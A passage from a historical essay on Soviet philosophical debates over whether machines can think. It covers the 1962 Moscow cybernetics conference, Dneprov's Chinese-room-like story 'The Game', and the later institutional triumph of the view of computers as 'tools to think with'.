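Bialik's specific objections are unknown, but other Soviet critics of the idea that machines could think published theirs or argued them at meetings. Some of these critics, like Berg, were leading promoters of cybernetics, so their objections are harder to dismiss than those of the pamphleteers of the early 1950s.

### Must a thinker be alive?

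In 1962 Berg stated that only living nerve cells can think and that machines "do not think and never will think". The annotator of a later edition of Kolmogorov's letter to Berg finds it telling that *The possible and the impossible in cybernetics* begins with Kolmogorov's theses and ends with an article by Berg.

Berg gave no argument for his remark, but M. N. Andryushchenko had already supplied one in the journal *Filosofskie nauki* ("Philosophical Sciences"). She held that a machine, however complicated, works by the laws of inorganic nature, while thought is a product of living matter. Borshchev, Rokhlin and Il'in replied to her in the same journal in *Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics* (1960). Their reply came two years before Berg's remark, but their argument applies to it as well.

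The three authors accepted that consciousness on Earth arose from life. They argued that anyone who concludes it can arise only from life mistakes the one case we know for the only possible one. They called this mistake "geocentricity", a failing that Engels had mocked. They added that in an age of space flight, people should be ready to meet conscious systems based on other forms of matter. Kolmogorov opened his theses with much the same thought the following year.

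They also answered the charge of mechanicism by comparing thought to life. They argued that life arose when inorganic matter became complex enough for a new quality to appear, and that a scientist who repeated this artificially would not be reducing life to chemistry. In the same way, they thought, a machine might become complex enough to acquire something like thought without anyone having reduced thought to physics.

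Andryushchenko had objected that a machine has no aims, needs or criteria of its own, so they described a machine that would have them. Artificial sense organs would supply it with information about the world, and its memory would hold human knowledge written in a formal language. A general program would use both to work out many possible plans of action. It would then choose the best plan by some criterion, such as preserving the machine's own structure, and this choice would amount to setting a goal.

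Her rejoinder, printed alongside, defends Berg's position better than his own remark does. A living thing must constantly exchange matter with its surroundings or it falls apart. That is why it has needs, and in her view sensation, aims and finally thought developed from them. She discussed imaginary solar-powered robots from a popular book, which move into the light to charge their batteries and return to the shade once the batteries are full. These robots look as if they want something, but a robot cut off from its surroundings stays intact, like the computers switched off at an industrial exhibition, whereas an animal would die.

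This is a real difference between a computer and an animal, but she did not show that thinking depends on it. A mathematician's need for food seems to have little to do with whether her proof is thinking, and engineers could presumably build a machine that decays unless it keeps feeding itself. Andryushchenko also conceded that a machine might have a quality "analogous to consciousness", and refused only to call this thinking. She expected great victories from organic synthesis, and claimed only that science had no facts in favour of thinkers made of inorganic material, which is a much weaker claim than Berg's "never".

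### Who sets the problems?

In the summer of 1962 about a thousand specialists, more than 200 of them from outside the city, met in Moscow to discuss the philosophical problems of cybernetics. The CIA report of 1964 dates the conference to June, while the English translation of Semkov (1962), in *The Philosophical Questions of Cybernetics*, gives 1–2 July. The two months differ by one letter in Russian, so one of the dates is probably a mistake. The sponsors included a Party committee of the Academy, and Berg opened the meeting with a speech about the uses of cybernetics in industry, research and planning. Six of the ten main reports dealt with artificial intelligence.

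The participants discussed three questions:

1. Can models reproduce complex human intellectual activity?
2. Can a machine surpass people, particularly in creative tasks such as formulating new problems?
3. Can a machine in principle have a consciousness like ours?

According to the CIA's summary, there was general agreement that the answer to the first question was yes. Semkov was more cautious, and wrote that there was not yet enough basis for a clear solution to the problem of "the brain and the machine".

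The neurophysiologist Pyotr Anokhin, speaking for the life scientists on creativity, argued that a machine can only solve problems people assign to it, using algorithms people put into it. He did not oppose cybernetics. In 1955 he had helped free brain research from strict Pavlovian doctrine, and at the conference he urged philosophers to explain why such different classes of phenomena share a common architecture.

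Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, and the control engineer A. A. Feldbaum disagreed with him, saying that some machines already posed and solved subsidiary problems of their own while working on a larger one. Glushkov added that the ability to teach differs from the ability to do, since someone may know how to give a machine a program that he could not carry out himself. The machine can therefore establish facts that its maker did not know. He thought even very simple programs could do this if they contained a conditional jump, an instruction that makes the next step depend on an earlier result.

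Soviet work on machine learning gave Sobolev some support. Mark Aizerman, at the Institute of Automation and Telemechanics in Moscow, taught a machine to recognise written digits without telling it what distinguishes a 2 from a 3. His program treated each image as a point in a space of many dimensions, on the assumption that similar images lie close together. Each training example gave its digit an influence over the surrounding space that weakened with distance. The program then assigned a new image to whichever digit had the strongest influence at the new image's point. Aizerman trained it on ten samples each of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and it recognised all 150 test images of each digit. With all ten digits it got 85 per cent right.

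People had given this machine a method of learning, but no rule for recognising a 2. Anokhin could still have replied that people had chosen its task. Glushkov and Feldbaum's subsidiary problems do not fully answer that objection, because they serve a main problem that someone else has set.

Kolmogorov's report at the conference addressed a related worry, that a machine cannot change the structure its builders gave it. He and Yuri Ofman had studied automata with a fixed number of simple elements and fixed connections. Such an automaton can still simulate a system that rebuilds itself and attaches new parts, as long as the simulated system stays within a given number of elements.

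Glushkov went further. He suggested that a computer given the laws of heredity, mutation and natural selection could in theory run through the whole of evolution, up to any level of consciousness, however high. He said that the Ukrainian Academy's computing centre had tried this on a limited scale, with very interesting results. In a full version, nobody would have set the simulated creatures their problems. But he specified that all this would happen on a purely informational plane, so his opponents could deny that the result was consciousness at all.

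Anokhin's view that a machine depends on methods of solution devised by people is now hard to maintain. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. It published the proof with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. Nobody could have put the solution into the machine, because nobody had one. However, people had posed the conjecture, so the proof does not show that a machine can find such problems itself.

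### Fourteen hundred people translate a sentence

The participants argued most sharply about consciousness. Some took the "black box" view that we credit other people with consciousness because they respond to things much as we do, so we should credit a machine that gives the same responses. The science-fiction writer Anatoly Dneprov had attacked this kind of reasoning a year earlier in a short story, "The Game". Dneprov was the pen name of Anatoly Mitskevich, a physicist who also ran a department at *Tekhnika–molodezhi*, the magazine that printed Kolmogorov's lecture. *A Russian Chinese Room story antedating Searle's 1980 discussion* (hardproblem.ru, 2018) gives the story in English.

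Professor Zarubin invites the 1,400 delegates of a congress of young mathematicians to play a game at Lenin Stadium. They sit in blocks on the grass. Each delegate receives a binary number from a neighbour, applies a simple rule and passes on the result. The narrator's rule is to keep only the first four digits, so when he hears 111010 he says 1110 to the girl in front of him. The game lasts about four hours in the heat, and the girl, a student from Saratov, leaves before the end.

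The next day Zarubin asks the delegates whether they know what they were doing, and whether any of them speaks Portuguese. They don't. He reveals that they translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian by acting out the parts of a Soviet computer, the Ural. The Georgians served as the memory that held the program, the Ukrainians had the rules of grammar and the Russians had the dictionary. In English the result reads, "The greatest goals are achieved through minor but continuous ekkedt." The last word should have been "effort", but it came out wrong because the student from Saratov had left.

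Zarubin concludes that even the most perfect imitation of thinking is not thinking. He argues that if the delegates had no idea what they were doing, nobody can talk about the thoughts of a device made of radio valves. Golovin, a delegate, objects that each of them was acting as a single neuron. Nobody supposes that a single neuron has thoughts, he says, because a thought is the joint product of many neurons. Zarubin replies that in that case "machine superthoughts" must have filled the air over the stadium, and Golovin sits down.

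Zarubin concludes too quickly that the whole did not understand the sentence because no part did. By the same reasoning, no Portuguese speaker understands Portuguese, since none of her nerve cells does. Kolmogorov's thesis that systems of many simple elements can gain new properties is a direct reply, and the story itself contains an example. The delegates' translation had a mistake that none of them could have noticed, because only the whole process amounted to a translation.

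Zarubin also misuses Turing. He tells the delegates that, according to Turing, you have to become a machine to find out whether machines can think. Turing had described this as the extreme form of a view he rejected, because by that standard nobody could know that another person thinks. He preferred the polite convention that everyone thinks, and Golovin makes much the same remark earlier in the story. In any case, the delegates had not become the machine, since each of them was only a switch in it.

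None of this proves that the stadium thought. Translating one sentence with a dictionary and rules of grammar is a narrow achievement, and the stadium would fail Kolmogorov's criterion because nobody could have discussed the sentence with it. The story better illustrates that a correct answer is weak evidence of understanding. András Gáspár made the point more generally in *A gépi gondolkodás lehetőségének tagadásával kapcsolatos szemléleti korlátokról*, a Hungarian Marxist study written about fifteen years later. He argued that however many of a system's responses we have checked, we have no right to predict the next one until we know how the responses are connected. That is too strict, since we predict other people's behaviour without knowing much about their brains, but it is a fair criticism of judging a machine by its answers alone.

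The historian Olessia Kirtchik (2023), in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, notes that Dneprov's story closely resembles the "Chinese room" that the American philosopher John Searle described in 1980. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, who sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following written rules for handling the symbols. Many critics gave Golovin's reply, that the man is only part of a system, which may understand as a whole. This reply works less well against Searle, because one person does all the work in his example, whereas Dneprov had spread the work over so many people that nobody would expect any one of them to understand. Searle suggested that the man could memorise the rules and leave the room, and would still not understand Chinese.

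### Thought as a social product

Opponents of the black-box view at the 1962 conference held that consciousness has a subjective element, which labour and social relations produced during human evolution. The unorthodox Marxist philosopher Evald Ilyenkov later took up the social argument. In a 1966 article, he and two co-authors wrote that Western cyberneticists were entangled in the problem of man and machine because they did not know how to pose it. The three saw it as a question of how people relate to one another through the machines they have made. Ilyenkov thought intelligence came from the social and material activity of generations of people and did not belong to the individual.

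This view had support in Soviet psychology. Lev Vygotsky (1896–1934) had described a child's development as an essentially social activity, and his theory, Kirtchik finds, remained dominant well into the 1960s and 1970s. If children learn to think by taking part in what other people do and say, an engineer who studies only the circuits of an adult brain misses much of what made that brain able to think.

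Ilyenkov also objected that human thought develops through contradictions, while a computer's binary logic excludes them. Kolmogorov had already addressed this kind of argument in 1961. He called himself a great sceptic in practice, but said it was wrong to hide behind the claim that a machine contains no dialectic. A more specific answer is that a computer with consistent circuits can still store two contradictory statements and work on the conflict between them, just as the nerve cells of an undecided person all obey the same laws of chemistry.

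Glushkov accepted part of the social argument. He told the conference that artificial systems could model any form of human thought as a flow of information, and that a machine could be "smarter" than one person or even a group, but not smarter than human society as a whole, because people had created machines for their own use. This is a weak reason, since making the machines does not guarantee that people will always know more than them. The argument would not have satisfied Ilyenkov, who denied that intelligence was the property of an isolated brain or machine.

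A better reply is to agree that thought is social and ask why a machine must remain outside society. Gáspár described human thought as natural hardware with software that comes mainly from society, and a machine might receive such software too. A follower of Vygotsky could object that children learn a culture by living and working with others, not by having it loaded into them. If so, a thinking machine would have to take part in human life, which is a demanding condition but does not make such a machine impossible.

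### Who prevailed?

In 1964, CIA analysts thought Kolmogorov's school was "in the ascendancy". In a Kazan Aviation Institute journal, Borshchev, Rokhlin and Il'in had by then reviewed the arguments against thinking machines and found none convincing. Glushkov, one of the most politically powerful Soviet cyberneticists, was on the same side. Popular and Party publications covered the debate widely, and the analysts considered it a rare example of intellectual freedom in the USSR.

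Kirtchik, who used the archives of the Academy of Sciences, reaches a very different conclusion. She finds that the view of computers as "tools to think with" won, and that both cybernetics enthusiasts and orthodox philosophers helped it win. Germogen Pospelov, a former air force general, headed the Academy's first council on artificial intelligence, set up in 1973. In 1986 he told his fellow academicians that artificial intelligence in the literal sense "does not exist and will not exist", while urging them to do more to develop it. The year before, he had written that a chess tournament with a computer was really a tournament between programmers.

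He and the computer scientist Dmitry Pospelov, who shared his surname and later co-edited the documents on Soviet computing, wanted systems to help manage factories, oilfields and eventually the national economy. Such systems had to use knowledge that nobody could fully put into formulas, so their designers studied how people think and act in real situations. This affected what counted as AI. The chess program Kaissa became world computer chess champion, but members of the AI programme assigned it to operations research because it did not imitate the way people play. The former world chess champion Mikhail Botvinnik worked on a program that was much closer to their idea of AI because it was based on a master's reasoning, but he never made it competitive. Aizerman's machine-learning group had no representatives on the Academy's AI bodies.

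The CIA and Kirtchik disagree less than they seem to. The CIA's analysts described an argument in the published literature of the early 1960s, and they had little evidence that one side was gaining beyond Kolmogorov's prestige, Glushkov's support and three authors in Kazan. Kirtchik studied what the organisers of a research field believed and promoted over the next quarter of a century. She concentrates on people who used the label "AI" within the Academy, so her conclusion may not hold for everyone who worked on learning machines. But she has much better evidence about which view won in Soviet institutions.

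The tool view seems to have won without anyone refuting Kolmogorov. An engineer who wants help running an oilfield does not have to decide whether the computer thinks, and the Academy was probably more willing to accept a modest description of AI. But the tool view is a poor argument against thinking machines. Marxist writers of the early 1960s liked to compare the computer with a microscope. They said it makes no sense to ask whether the microscope or the person sees better, only whether a person sees better with a microscope. Gáspár replied that by this reasoning an aeroplane does not fly, and a person merely flies better with one than without. He admitted that, influenced by the books he had read, he had set out to prove machine thought impossible, and that he changed his mind when he found their arguments unsound.
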